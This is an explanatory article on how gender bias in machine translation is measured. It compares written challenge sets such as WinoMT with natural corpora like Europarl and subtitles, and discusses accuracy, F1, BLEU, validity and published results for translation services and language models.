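# Challenge Sets and Natural Corpora for Measuring Gender Bias in Machine Translation

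## Why translation must choose a gender, and how the choice is tested

Gender bias in machine translation is a pattern of errors in which systems misstate the gender of people in a text, most often by translating women as men, or supply a gender that the text never gave. These systems include dedicated services such as Google Translate and DeepL, as well as the general-purpose large language models behind chatbots. Languages differ in how much they reveal about a person's gender, so a translation often has to specify a gender that the original leaves out or indicates only with a single pronoun.

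Reports of the problem go back to 2004. The best-known complaint came ten years later, from the historian of science Londa Schiebinger. As Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2021) recount in their survey *Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, she used a commercial system to translate one of her own interviews, and it referred to her as "he" even though the text contained several feminine words. Language-processing experts at a workshop she organised listened for about 20 minutes and told her they could fix it, but they have not. Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues (2025), in *A decade of gender bias in machine translation*, reviewed 133 papers and found broad agreement that systems of every generation, including large language models, still default to masculine forms and repeat stereotypes. Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2026), in *ConGA*, found that two recent models also overused masculine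 forms when translating from English into Italian.

All such findings depend on tests. Some researchers write the test sentences themselves, and others collect text that people produced for other reasons. How much to trust a result depends a good deal on which kind of text the researchers used.

### One sentence in three languages

Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues sort languages into three groups and show the difference with one sentence about a friend.

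| Language | Group | The sentence | Words that show gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | Genderless | O iyi bir arkadaş | None |
| English | Notional gender | He is a good friend / She is a good friend | One |
| Spanish | Grammatical gender | Él es un buen amigo / Ella es una buena amiga | Four |

Genderless languages, such as Turkish and Finnish, express gender only in a few basic word pairs, mostly for relatives (Finnish *sisko*, sister, and *veli*, brother). Turkish *o* means both "he" and "she". Notional gender languages, such as English and Danish, also have gendered pronouns and a few gendered nouns like "actress". Many writers call these "natural gender" languages, but that term suggests that the pronouns track biology. In grammatical gender languages, such as Spanish, Italian and Arabic, every noun belongs to a gender class, and articles, adjectives and some verb forms must agree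 with it.

The grammatical gender of a word for an object is a formality that harms no one. The word for "moon", for example, is masculine in German and feminine in French. Tests of gender bias therefore cover only words that refer to people and are gender-marked, which means their form shows whether the person is feminine or masculine. Italian *contenta* and *contento* (happy) are gender-marked, but the plural *sensibili* (sensitive) is not, because the same form is used for both genders.

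The difficulty of the task depends on the direction of translation. Gender marking is lost from Spanish into Turkish. From Turkish into English, a system has to choose "he" or "she" even though the Turkish pronoun doesn't mark gender. From English into Spanish, it has to make an article, an adjective and a noun match the gender of a single pronoun, which it can't determine from the pronoun if the English sentence begins with "I" or "you".

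### What the source reveals

In "She is a good friend", the pronoun "she" shows that the friend is female, so a Spanish translation that uses *amigo* is wrong. The cue can also be something other than a nearby pronoun. Rescigno and colleagues give the example of a sentence that begins "Women have been trained to think that we are overreacting", where "we" is feminine because it refers to "women".

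Suppose a woman says "I am a good friend". The correct Spanish is *Soy una buena amiga*, but nothing in the written English shows that the speaker is a woman. Her voice, an earlier sentence or a note about the speaker could show it. A system that receives only this sentence as text can get the gender right only by luck, but the same system might get it right if it also received the previous paragraph. Most research works one sentence at a time, including 118 of the 133 papers in the review by Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues, although current language models can take in whole documents.

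With no speaker or context, the Turkish sentence is an ambiguous source. It gives no information about the friend's gender, so "he" and "she" are equally defensible. Human translators face the same problem. Daphne du Maurier never states the gender of the cook in her novel *Rebecca*, so translators into five grammatical gender languages each had to make the cook a man or a woman. In 2018, Google Translate began to show both forms for some ambiguous queries, such as the Italian *professoressa* and *professore* for "professor". Neither gender is an error in a single translation of an ambiguous source, so bias can show only in the pattern over many translations, or in a gendered form that the system had a good way to avoid.

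One sentence can contain more than one of these situations. In "She is a good friend of my neighbour", the friend is a woman, but the neighbour (*vecino* or *vecina*) could be of any gender. Test designers also partly decide where the boundaries between situations lie. In *Gender in Danger?*, Bentivogli, Savoldi and colleagues (2020) accept a first name such as Paul as evidence of gender. Rescigno and colleagues mark most names as ambiguous, except those of well-known public figures, because naming customs vary between cultures and a name may not match a person's pronouns. A masculine ending based only on a first name can therefore count as correct in one data set and as an unsupported guess in the other.

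### Three harms

Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues distinguish three kinds of harm that wrong gender endings can cause. A test that detects one kind well can miss another completely.

Under-representation means that the output contains too few feminine forms, because the system translates women as men or defaults to masculine forms when a person's gender is unknown. Stereotyping means that the system chooses gender based on assumptions about a role, such as making teachers feminine and lecturers masculine. Worse service harms the person using the system. For example, a woman who translates her own biography has to spend time fixing masculine forms that would be correct for a man.

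Counting feminine forms is not enough to detect stereotyping. In February 2025, Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues gave DeepL and Google Translate two Finnish sentences with the genderless pronoun *hän*, one about a doctor and one about a nurse. The output was "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." It has one masculine and one feminine pronoun, but they follow the occupational stereotype. Conversely, a system that made everyone masculine would show no occupational stereotype but would leave no women in the translation.

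Researchers usually report two differences to distinguish these. The gender gap is the score on masculine cases minus the score on feminine cases. The stereotype gap is the score on cases that fit an occupational stereotype, such as a female nurse, minus the score on cases that go against it, such as a male nurse. Neither gap directly measures the third harm, because neither includes the time users spend on corrections.

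Under-representation also affects people who are neither men nor women, and most tests are designed in a way that cannot detect it. Of the 133 papers in the 2025 review, 105 treat gender as binary. Stańczak and Augenstein (2021), in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, found the same pattern across 304 papers on language technology in general. Some Spanish speakers have developed a neutral ending, which turns the example sentence into *Elle es une buene amigue*. A test that accepts only *amigo* or *amiga* cannot give that translation credit.

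### Accuracy, F1 and BLEU

Accuracy is the share of cases a system gets right. If a test has 50 women and 50 men, and a system translates all the men correctly but only 20 of the women, making the other 30 masculine, its accuracy is 70%.

F1 combines two rates into one score for each gender. Precision is the share of the system's feminine outputs that are correct, here 20 out of 20. Recall is the share of the women the system translated as feminine, here 20 out of 50. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays close to the lower value, so high precision cannot make up for poor recall. The feminine F1 is 57 out of 100. Masculine recall is perfect, but precision is only 50 out of 80, so the masculine F1 is 77. The gender gap, the difference between the two F1 scores, is 20 points.

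These numbers depend on the base rate, the share of feminine, masculine or stereotypical cases in the test. If the same system is tested on 90 men and 10 women and still gets every man and four in ten women right, its accuracy jumps to 94%. But the gender gap in F1 doubles to 40 points, because the few women translated as men barely lower the masculine score. The same behaviour therefore looks nearly flawless by one measure and twice as biased by the other. A program that output masculine forms for everyone would reach 90% accuracy on that test. Stańczak and Augenstein report that many data sets in language technology severely under-represent women, and evaluation on them may fail to reveal bias.

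BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) introduced in *Bleu*, measures overall translation quality by comparing a system's output with one or more human translations, known as references. As Papineni (2002) explains in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, a program counts how many runs of one, two, three and four words in the output also occur in a reference, averages the four match rates, and applies a penalty if the output is too short. The score lies between 0 and 1, though researchers usually multiply it by 100. BLEU is cheap and fast, and in early trials it agreed closely with human judges.

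BLEU doesn't weight words by their importance, though. Suppose a woman says "I am very happy to be here tonight", and the reference is *Estoy muy contenta de estar aquí esta noche*. One system outputs *contento*, which wrongly marks the speaker as male. Another outputs *feliz*, an equally good translation of "happy" that has the same form for men and women. Each output differs from the reference only in the third word, so both match the same sequences of words, and BLEU gives the wrong translation the same score as the correct one.

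The loss is also tiny over a whole test. One wrong ending in the middle of a sentence lowers BLEU by about 0.014 points out of 100 in a set of 1,000 sentences of 20 words each, if the rest of the output matches the reference. Differences between systems in word order, vocabulary and length easily have a larger effect on the score.

### Sentences written for a test, and text that people produced

A challenge set is a test set of sentences written or generated to probe one ability. For *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation*, Isabelle, Cherry and Foster (2017) wrote 108 short English sentences, each built around one known difficulty of translating into French, and had native speakers answer a yes-or-no question about each translation. Their results show that large differences between systems can barely affect BLEU scores. Extra French training text raised an older, phrase-based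 system's BLEU score by 2.3 points and its success rate on the challenge set by one percentage point. A neural system beat this improved version by only 0.4 BLEU points, but by 21 percentage points on the challenge set.

A natural corpus is a collection of text or speech, such as parliamentary debates, film subtitles or product reviews, that people produced for some purpose other than testing. A selected natural test set falls between a natural corpus and a challenge set. To build one, researchers search a natural corpus for sentences in which gender must be translated, then usually balance and annotate them.

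Construct validity, an idea from measurement theory, is whether a test measures what it is said to measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) explains that a construct such as bias cannot be observed directly. Researchers see only data, here the endings of words, and need assumptions to draw conclusions about bias. If a system correctly translates "She is a nurse" into Spanish with *enfermera*, it may have used the pronoun, or it may produce *enfermera* for every nurse. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) raises this objection to standard evaluations, which check whether the gender in the output matches the source and so cannot separate use of context from reliance on a stereotype. Including a male nurse in the test set would help distinguish the two.

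External validity is whether a result holds for texts and users outside the test. Coverage is how much of the range of gender phenomena, languages and text types a test contains. A set containing only sentences about occupations does not cover a speaker describing her childhood, however many occupations it lists. Language coverage is limited across the field. English–German appears in 58 of the 133 papers in the 2025 review, English–French in 47 and English–Spanish in 46, while most other pairs appear once or twice.

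Weak evidence on these points is also common outside translation. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 tests of language models and found that only 53% of the articles presented any evidence for construct validity. They treat the items in a test as a sample from a much larger set of possible items, so how the items are chosen matters as much as how many there are. Isabelle and colleagues had accepted that their own method was limited in this way, and that predicting performance on new text still required randomly chosen real text.

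The disagreement is sharper in research on gender. Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019) conceded in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* that the synthetic sentences in their challenge set, WinoMT, might introduce artificial biases, and Bentivogli and colleagues argued a year later that such sets may lead to unreliable conclusions. But ordinary text contains so few gender-marked words referring to people that a general score such as BLEU cannot isolate them.

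## WinoMT: written sentences with a known answer

WinoMT avoids this shortage because nearly every sentence in it mentions a person whose gender the text reveals. Stanovsky and colleagues assembled it from two sets of English sentences that other researchers had written a year earlier to test something else. WinoMT has since become a common starting point for new tests. *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020* (2020) extends it to Czech and Polish, Kappl's *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (2025) translates part of it into German, and *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) adds a Basque version.

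### Where the 3,888 sentences come from

The two older sets, Winogender and WinoBias, test coreference resolution, which means working out whom or what a pronoun refers to. In *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) built Winogender around 60 occupations, each paired with another person, such as a paramedic with a passenger. In the sentence that begins "The paramedic performed CPR on the passenger even though she", "she" is the paramedic if the ending is "knew it was too late" and the passenger if it is "was already dead". Each sentence also exists with "he" and "they", and in a version with "someone" in place of the passenger, which makes 60 × 2 × 3 × 2, or 720 sentences. People find them easy, and 94.9% of 7,200 answers from crowd workers matched the intended one.

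WinoBias comes from a separate paper with the same main title, *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018). Each sentence mentions two occupations from a list of 40. In some sentences, working out who the pronoun refers to requires knowledge of the world, as in "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design". In others, grammar alone determines who the pronoun refers to. "The developer called the cashier and thanked her" would be an example, because "her" would have to be "herself" to refer to the developer.

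WinoMT also takes its stereotypes from WinoBias. Zhao and colleagues used US labour statistics to classify an occupation as stereotypically female if women made up more than 50% of its workers, and as stereotypically male if they made up less. Carpenters (2% women) and secretaries (95%) are clear cases, but salespeople (48%) and editors (52%) are close to even, and a male salesperson still counts as fitting a stereotype while a male editor counts as going against one.

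WinoMT joins the Winogender and WinoBias sets. It has 1,826 sentences about a man, 1,822 about a woman and 240 with a neutral pronoun. Only the WinoBias part has stereotype labels, with 1,584 sentences that fit a stereotype and 1,584 that go against one.

### One sentence through the procedure

In the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the procedure", "her" refers to the doctor, so the doctor is a woman. To translate "doctor" into Spanish with the right gender, a system has to work out, at least implicitly, who "her" is. Stanovsky and colleagues therefore reused the pronoun tests for translation, using a three-step method.

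1. The system translates it. One output was "El doctor le pidio a la enfermera que le ayudara con el procedimiento".
2. A word-alignment program matches each English word with its Spanish counterpart, which links "the doctor" to *el doctor*.
3. A second program, which analyses word forms, reads the gender of *el doctor* from the article and the noun. It is masculine.

The recorded answer is feminine, so the translation counts as wrong. *La doctora* would have been right. The gender the system gives the nurse does not affect the score.

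The test could cover eight languages at once because no step requires a human translation for comparison. Researchers who want reference translations have to commission them. For *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025), paid professionals wrote a masculine and a feminine version of each sentence they received, in French, Spanish, Ukrainian and Russian.

Stanovsky and colleagues report accuracy, the gender gap and the stereotype gap, and define both gaps as differences in F1. But Kappl found that their published code calculates the stereotype gap as a difference in accuracy. The printed results support this. Google's Spanish translations were right in 67% of the sentences that fit a stereotype and 46% of those that didn't, and the reported gap is 21.3. The reported gap also matches the difference in accuracy, allowing for rounding, in the other seven languages.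 The choice between F1 and accuracy matters little on a balanced set, but anyone who recomputes the gap from the paper's definition may get a different number.

The automatic detection of gender is fairly accurate. Stanovsky and colleagues drew 100 translations for each system and language and asked two native speakers to mark the gender of the person in question. The program's labels matched theirs in 87% of cases on average, and the speakers agreed with each other in 90%. Some of the program's errors don't clearly raise or lower the measured bias. For instance, the Hebrew words for a male and a female baker look the same without vowel marks. Other errors probably make systems look more biased than they are. Stanovsky and colleagues note that Spanish *sastre* (tailor) and French *soldat* (soldier) have no feminine form, so a system can be marked wrong for using the only word available.

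### The 2019 results

Stanovsky and colleagues tested four commercial services and two academic systems. All six have since changed or disappeared, so the results don't describe current systems, but they show how much the conclusions depend on the choice of score.

| Service and language | Accuracy (%) | Gender gap | Stereotype gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate, Spanish | 53.1 | 23.4 | 21.3 |
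| Microsoft Translator, German | 74.1 | 0.0 | 30.2 |
| SYSTRAN, Arabic | 47.0 | 49.4 | 5.3 |

Google's 53.1% is poor, because a program that ignored the pronouns and made every person masculine would get 1,826 of the 3,888 sentences right, or 47%.

Microsoft's German result had the highest accuracy in the whole comparison and was the only commercial result with no gender gap. Yet its stereotype gap was the worst of the four German results, and across all languages only three results for Hebrew were worse. A system can have a large stereotype gap and no gender gap if it makes the same errors for women and men. Suppose a test has 100 women and 100 men, half of each in jobs that fit the stereotype. For women and men alike, a system gets 45 of 50 right when the job fits and 30 of 50 when it doesn't. Its accuracy is 75%, and its stereotype gap is 90 minus 60, or 30 points. It translates 25 women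 as men and 25 men as women, so the F1 scores are equal and the gender gap is zero. These are almost exactly Microsoft's numbers. A reader who saw only the gender gap would wrongly conclude that the system was fair, because the errors in the two directions cancel out.

SYSTRAN's Arabic output shows the opposite pattern, with the largest gender gap and the smallest stereotype gap of all the commercial results. A strong masculine default would produce this, because the system would translate most women with masculine forms whatever their occupation.

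### What a change of pronoun can prove

The best argument for written sentences is that they come in pairs. Consider "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books", and the same sentence with "he". Only the pronoun differs, so it must be the cause of any change in the output. If a system outputs the feminine *la bibliotecaria* both times, the pronoun had no effect on the noun. Rudinger and colleagues used their pairs to test coreference programs. An older, rule-based program gave different answers to 68% of the pairs in which only "he" and "she" differed, and a neural one to 13%. The right answer never depends on the pronoun's gender, so each change involved at least one mistake.

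It is hard to compare a system's performance on women and men fairly using real text. For *Collecting a Large-Scale Gender Bias Dataset for Coreference Resolution and Machine Translation* (2021), Levy, Lazar and Stanovsky searched encyclopedia articles and scientific papers for sentences that link an occupation to a pronoun, and found about three times as many masculine pronouns as feminine ones. The women and men in such text also tend to have different jobs and appear in different kinds of sentence. If a system does worse on the women, any of these differences could be the reason. WinoMT removes them, and its even split between women and men keeps a skewed base rate from distorting the scores.

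The usual scores make little use of this strength, though, because accuracy and both gaps are averages over separate sentences. A system that outputs *la bibliotecaria* for every librarian gets credit for half of these sentences even though it ignores the pronoun. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025) introduced a stricter score, Minimal Pair Accuracy, which gives credit only if the system gets both members of a pair right.

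The Winogender sentences are also imperfectly controlled. In *WinoPron*, Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024) found typing errors and pairs that should have been identical up to the pronoun but weren't. The grammatical forms are also uneven: 89 templates use "he" or "she", 27 use "his" or "her" before a noun, and only 4 use "him" or "her" as an object. When they corrected the set and balanced the forms, the scores of nine coreference models fell by 10 points on average, partly because the new set had many more object pronouns, which were harder for all the models. These faults mostly affect comparisons between the paramedic and the passenger. Swapping "he" for "she" within a sentence still changes only the pronoun, so the comparison that matters most for gender bias is still valid.

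### The pretty doctor

Stanovsky and colleagues also tested Google Translate after adding "pretty" before every woman's occupation and "handsome" before every man's, so that the example became "The pretty doctor asked the nurse to help her". Accuracy rose by 10.4 points in Spanish, to 63.5%, by 11.2 points in Russian and by 4.5 in Ukrainian. In one Spanish sentence, the translation for a female baker changed from *el panadero* to *la panadera bonita*.

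They took this as further evidence of bias, reasoning that "doctor" makes a masculine translation more likely and "pretty" counteracts that effect. Although this is a natural reading, the experiment had no control of its own, and nobody had tested how adding "handsome" would affect translations of sentences about a female doctor.

Troles and Schmid (2021) ran something close to that check in *Extending Challenge Sets to Uncover Gender Bias in Machine Translation*. They chose ten adjectives that computer models of word meaning associate with women, such as "sassy" and "brunette", and ten associated with men, such as "grizzled" and "eminent". They added each of the 20 in turn to all 3,168 WinoBias sentences and translated everything into German with DeepL, Microsoft Translator and Google Translate. Both groups of adjectives produced more feminine translations, though Troles and Schmid had expected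 the masculine adjectives to produce more masculine ones. The table gives the share of translations in the feminine form.

| Service | No adjective | Masculine adjective | Feminine adjective |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepL | 41.7% | 44.6% | 49.5% |
| Microsoft Translator | 35.8% | 39.3% | 42.5% |
| Google Translate | 33.2% | 37.9% | 40.1% |

For Google, even a masculine adjective like "grizzled" increased the number of feminine forms by more than half as much as "sassy" did. Because the systems had used too few feminine forms, the extra ones were often correct. DeepL gave 78% of the women the correct gender without an adjective, 84% with a masculine adjective and 90% with a feminine one. Troles and Schmid concluded that Stanovsky and colleagues could very likely have put "handsome" before everyone and still seen accuracy rise. Stereotypes explain some of the "pretty doctor" effect, since feminine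 adjectives changed the output more than masculine ones. The rest comes from the presence of any adjective, and nobody has established why that matters.

Troles and Schmid also wrote 4,158 new sentences without any pronoun, combining 99 occupations with verbs that word-meaning models associate with one gender. "The X dances in the club" has a feminine verb and "The X boasts about the new car" a masculine one. The sentences don't reveal the person's gender, so neither a masculine nor a feminine translation is wrong. DeepL used feminine forms in 11.9% of the sentences with feminine verbs and 6.6% of those with masculine verbs. The difference was smaller for Microsoft, and for Google it was too small to distinguish from chance. The occupation mattered much more than the verb. Even when the verb was feminine, all three services used feminine forms in fewer than 2% of sentences with neutral or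 typically male occupations, while DeepL used them in 25.1% of those with typically female occupations.

The extended set has 70,686 sentences, including the originals, almost 20 times as many as WinoMT. Its coverage has grown far less, because 63,360 of those sentences are old ones with one word added.

### Two people, one pronoun

Every WinoMT sentence follows roughly the same plan: two people, at least one of them named by an occupation, and a pronoun that refers to one of them. No sentence is in the first person, and the score covers the occupation noun but not the adjectives or verbs that must agree with it. The vocabulary is 1,868 words, and sentences average 14.3 words, compared with 30.6 for the real sentences that Levy and colleagues collected. Levy and colleagues object that such artificial text is unlike anything in a system's training data, which may make the system fall back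 on its defaults. If so, the test would measure how a system handles unfamiliar text and would overstate the bias in ordinary use.

Zhao and colleagues had already seen a hint of this in coreference resolution. On the WinoBias sentences that require world knowledge, their neural program, retrained on text with the names removed, scored 21.3 F1 points higher on stereotypical sentences than on the others. When they swapped the gender of everyone in OntoNotes, a natural corpus, the same program's score fell only from 66.4 to 65.9. The two comparisons aren't equivalent, because the second averages over people with all sorts of jobs and many with none. Still, Zhao and colleagues concluded that programs often ignore gender when the text offers enough other clues and tend to rely on it in hard examples, which WinoBias deliberately includes.

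So the bias behind a bad score on WinoMT may be smaller in ordinary text. A good score is even weaker evidence of how a system treats ordinary text. Rudinger and colleagues warned that their own sentences can reveal that a system is biased but can't show that it is free of bias, and Zhao and colleagues gave the same warning about WinoBias. If swapping a pronoun leads to an error, the error is real, however odd the sentence. But a system that gets gender right for 60 occupations in one type of sentence could still get it wrong in a diary, a football report or a sentence about another occupation.

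### A shortcut that the score rewards

Stanovsky and colleagues worried more specifically that WinoMT "would probably be easy to overfit". A system overfits a test when it gets better at the test without getting better at the task. In *Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It*, Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2020) found a way this can happen by looking at the person WinoMT doesn't score.

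In "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", the developer is a woman and the designer could be anyone. A system that links "she" to the developer will make the developer feminine, but a system that makes everyone feminine whenever it sees "she" scores just as well. To distinguish the two, Saunders and colleagues labelled the other person in every sentence and measured how often the translation gave that person the pronoun's gender. Since the source is ambiguous, a feminine designer isn't an error in itself, so they looked at how much the rate rose after someone had tried to make a system fairer. A large rise means that the system is applying the new gender information to people it doesn't belong to.

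They trained ordinary English–German and English–Spanish systems a little further on several versions of a set of a few hundred short sentences. One version had sentences such as "the trainer finished her work". Another marked gender with a tag after the noun instead of a pronoun, so a feminine tag followed "trainer" and the sentence ended "finished the work". A third version mentioned two people with different gender tags. For the systems trained on tags, the test sentences also had the correct tag after the person being scored. The occupations in the training sentences didn't appear in WinoMT, so the systems couldn't memorise the answers.

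| Extra training | German accuracy | German spillover | Spanish accuracy | Spanish spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1% | – | 49.6% | – |
| One person, pronoun | 82.3% | +27.4 | 66.3% | +29.7 |
| One person, tag | 84.1% | +24.2 | 70.9% | +13.2 |
| Two people, different tags | 77.4% | +1.1 | 80.6% | +0.3 |

Spillover is the rise, in percentage points, in how often the second person's form matches the scored person's gender. By the original score, tagging one person worked very well in German, better than any other method Saunders and colleagues tried. But the system also applied the tag's gender to the second person, who had no tag, even though the tag stood directly after the right noun. The version with two people removed nearly all the spillover but scored almost 7 points lower in German, so anyone choosing a German system by WinoMT accuracy would have picked the one that spread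 the tag.

With the pronoun sentences, the system gave the pronoun's gender more often to the person the pronoun did not refer to than to the person it did. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the system had learned to apply the gender to the person mentioned first. In about two thirds of WinoMT's sentences, that is the person the pronoun does not refer to.

BLEU did not reveal any of this, as it stayed within 0.3 points of the starting system throughout. The worry about overfitting was justified, although the cause was a shortcut rather than memorised sentences. The remedy was to score both people in the existing sentences, so no new ones were needed. Saunders and colleagues then built a version that used "they" throughout, with invented neutral endings as the right answers. Their best Spanish system produced the neutral form for 56.5% of the people who should have had it.

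### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Kappl tested five translation services and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, on 288 sentences translated from WinoMT into German. German nouns show gender, so the source already has *die Managerin* for a female manager, and the system only has to preserve the gender. Google Translate nevertheless turned *die Managerin* into the masculine *el gerente*. Its Spanish accuracy was 66.8%, with a gender gap of 11.9 and a stereotype gap of 15.6. GPT-4o-mini reached 95.8%, with gaps of 1.7 and −0.8. The difference between Google's 66.8% and the 53.1% of 2019 is not evidence of progress, because the German sentences make the task easier.

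GPT-4o-mini was also the most accurate of the six in every other language, but its accuracy varied widely. In Russian it got only 55.4% right and did 15.5 points better on people who went against the stereotype than on people who fit it, as measured on 121 sentences of each kind. Kappl adds that the alignment program struggled with German sentence structure and that outputs it couldn't read counted as errors, so the true accuracies may be higher. Russian scores were also low for every commercial service in 2019, and errors by the tools that read the word endings may be part of the reason.

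*Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, by Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, uses the English sentences again, this time translating them into Italian. It compares three decoder-only models of the same size. Decoder-only models, the design behind today's chatbots, translate by continuing a text word by word, while older encoder-decoder systems have a separate component for reading the source. Llama 2 is a general language model. TowerBase is Llama 2 after further training on text in several languages, including translations, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase after training to follow instructions for translation tasks. The table also includes mBART, the best encoder-decoder system from the group's earlier work. All figures are percentages.

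| Model | Accuracy, all | Men | Women | Both sentences of a pair right | Masculine share with "they" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 48.9 | 80.8 | 23.3 | 13.1 | 85.3 |
| TowerBase | 47.4 | 78.4 | 22.6 | 12.3 | 85.6 |
| TowerInstruct | 58.6 | 72.9 | 52.0 | 36.7 | 75.2 |
| mBART | 60.9 | 83.2 | 46.5 | 38.5 | – |

The newer design brought no general advantage, since mBART still has the highest overall accuracy. Further training on translations didn't help either, although it is known to improve general translation quality. Instruction training more than doubled the accuracy for women but lowered it by about 6 points for men. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, well behind the current leaders. But Manna and colleagues also show two mistakes that ChatGPT made in September 2025. It used the feminine *la governante* for a housekeeper referred to as "he", and the masculine *il contadino*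 for a farmer referred to as "she". Two examples are too few to show how often this happens.

The three accuracy columns are consistent with each other only if all 240 sentences with a neutral pronoun count as errors, which would limit even a perfect system to 93.8% overall. Some researchers leave these sentences out. *How sensitive are translation systems to extra contexts?* (2022), for example, uses only the other 3,648. Excluding them would raise Llama 2's overall score from 48.9% to 52.1% for the same translations.

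The results for pairs are more informative than the averages. TowerBase adapted to the pronoun in only 195 of 1,584 pairs. Llama 2 did hardly better, because it used the feminine form only 9.9% of the time when a woman had a typically male job. At least nine in ten of the pairs with such jobs therefore failed.

### Prior Bias

A system can ignore a pronoun because it follows a stereotype or because it makes nearly everyone masculine. To measure this default directly, Manna and colleagues introduced Prior Bias, the share of masculine and feminine forms that a model produces when the source gives no gender. They replaced the pronouns in WinoMT's gendered sentences with neutral ones, as in "The developer visited the hairdresser because they needed to cut their hair", rather than using its 240 neutral sentences. Gautam and colleagues found "they" the biggest source of ambiguity when they wrote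 sentences of this type, because it can also be plural. This ambiguity matters little here, since neither reading reveals the developer's gender.

Llama 2 and TowerBase used masculine forms for about 85% of the people referred to as "they", and TowerInstruct did so for 75%. These percentages exclude outputs in which the program couldn't detect a gender. Comparing them with the accuracy for women gives a rough estimate of the effect of the word "she". Llama 2 used feminine forms for 14.7% of people with "they" and 23.3% of people with "she", a difference of about 9 points. For TowerInstruct the difference was about 27 points, from 24.8% to 52.0%. The real effects are probably a little larger, because the accuracy scores count outputs with no detected gender as errors, and these made up between 9% and 13% of each model's translations.

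TowerInstruct therefore has a weaker masculine default and also responds more to the pronoun. Whether it applies the pronoun to the right person is less certain. Manna and colleagues examined the second person in each sentence through attention, a measure of how heavily a model weighs one word while producing another. In pairs that TowerInstruct translated correctly, the part of the model most sensitive to "she" gave it a weight of 0.19 while producing the right person's occupation and 0.04 while producing the other's. This is encouraging, but attention is only indirect evidence of what causes an output, and the study doesn't report which endings the second person received. Saunders and colleagues' check would show whether TowerInstruct applies the pronoun to the right person.

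Like any count of feminine forms, Prior Bias can miss stereotyping. About half the occupations in WinoBias are typically male, so a model that gave every occupation its stereotypical gender, making carpenters men and secretaries women, would use masculine forms about half the time.

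## Parliament speeches and film subtitles: ordinary speech with little to score

WinoMT has no first-person sentences, in which English usually leaves the speaker's gender open. To test such sentences in natural text, researchers turned early on to speech, which is full of "I" and "you". They mostly used Europarl, which contains translated European Parliament debates, and OpenSubtitles, which contains translated film subtitles.

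Both collections are very large, but words marked for the speaker's gender are rare in them. The early studies also relied mainly on BLEU, which can't score those words separately. A larger sample would provide more of them but wouldn't remove this limitation of BLEU.

### Scores that rose for other reasons

The Europarl text doesn't state whether a speaker is a woman or a man. Rabinovich and colleagues (2016), in *Personalized Machine Translation*, added speakers' genders from the Parliament's web pages about its members. Vanmassenhove, Hardmeier and Way (2019), in *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation*, extended the method to 20 language pairs. They trained two systems for ten of those pairs, an ordinary one and one that received the speaker's gender as a tag before every English sentence. They compared the two on separate French test sets for female and male speakers. The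 table gives the BLEU scores.

| Test set | Without tag | With tag | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, all sentences | 37.58 | 38.71 | 1.13 |
| Women, all sentences | 37.75 | 38.97 | 1.22 |
| Men, sentences with "I" | 39.00 | 39.66 | 0.66 |
| Women, sentences with "I" | 37.32 | 38.57 | 1.25 |

On sentences with "I", the ordinary system scored 1.68 points lower for women than for men. Savoldi and colleagues interpret this as the system serving women less well. They may be right, but the women and men said different things, so gender might not be the cause. On the sets with all kinds of sentences, the women's score was slightly higher.

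The gain from the tag is easier to interpret, because it is measured between two translations of the same sentences. Women's sentences with "I" gained almost twice as much as men's, as one would expect if the tag corrected masculine endings. But women's sentences in general gained nearly as much as those with "I", although "I" is rare in Europarl. Results for other languages are also hard to explain by corrected endings. The tag raised the score by 0.31 points for Danish, where no word agrees with the speaker's gender, and lowered it by 0.19 for Spanish, where many words do.

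Vanmassenhove and colleagues read the French translations and found that the tag sometimes corrected an ending, such as *heureux* (happy) to *heureuse* for a woman, and sometimes failed to. It also changed word choice. Where the ordinary system wrote *un nombre de commentaires* (a number of comments), the tagged one wrote *plusieurs remarques* (several remarks). Both are correct, but the second matched the reference and raised the score. Vanmassenhove and colleagues suggest that the system had learned differences in how women and men speak, and they acknowledge that better gender agreement hardly affects BLEU.

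An experiment with Hebrew shows more directly that a BLEU gain can be unrelated to gender. In *Filling Gender & Number Gaps in Neural Machine Translation with Black-box Context Injection*, Moryossef, Aharoni and Goldberg (2019) used Google Translate to translate the 1,244 sentences of a Sarah Silverman stand-up show into Hebrew, with the Hebrew subtitles as references. They put a few words such as "She said:" before each sentence and deleted the translation of those words from the output. Hebrew verbs can show the speaker's gender, so a grammar-analysis program could also count how many verbs with "I" as their subject were feminine.

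| Words added | BLEU | Feminine verbs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.67 | Far fewer than in the subtitles |
| "He said" | 19.20 | Fewer still |
| "I said" | 19.84 | About as many as with no added words |
| "She said" | 20.80 | Much closer to the subtitles |

Adding "He said" gave the wrong gender for the speaker and made the verbs less accurate, yet BLEU rose by half a point. Adding "I said" raised BLEU by 1.17 points without much change in the share of feminine verbs. Moryossef and colleagues suspect that the word "said" prompts the system to use a more conversational style, which suits a comedy show. If so, the fairest estimate of gender's contribution is the difference between the scores for "She said" and "I said". That difference is 0.96 points, less than half of the 2.13 points that "She said" added.

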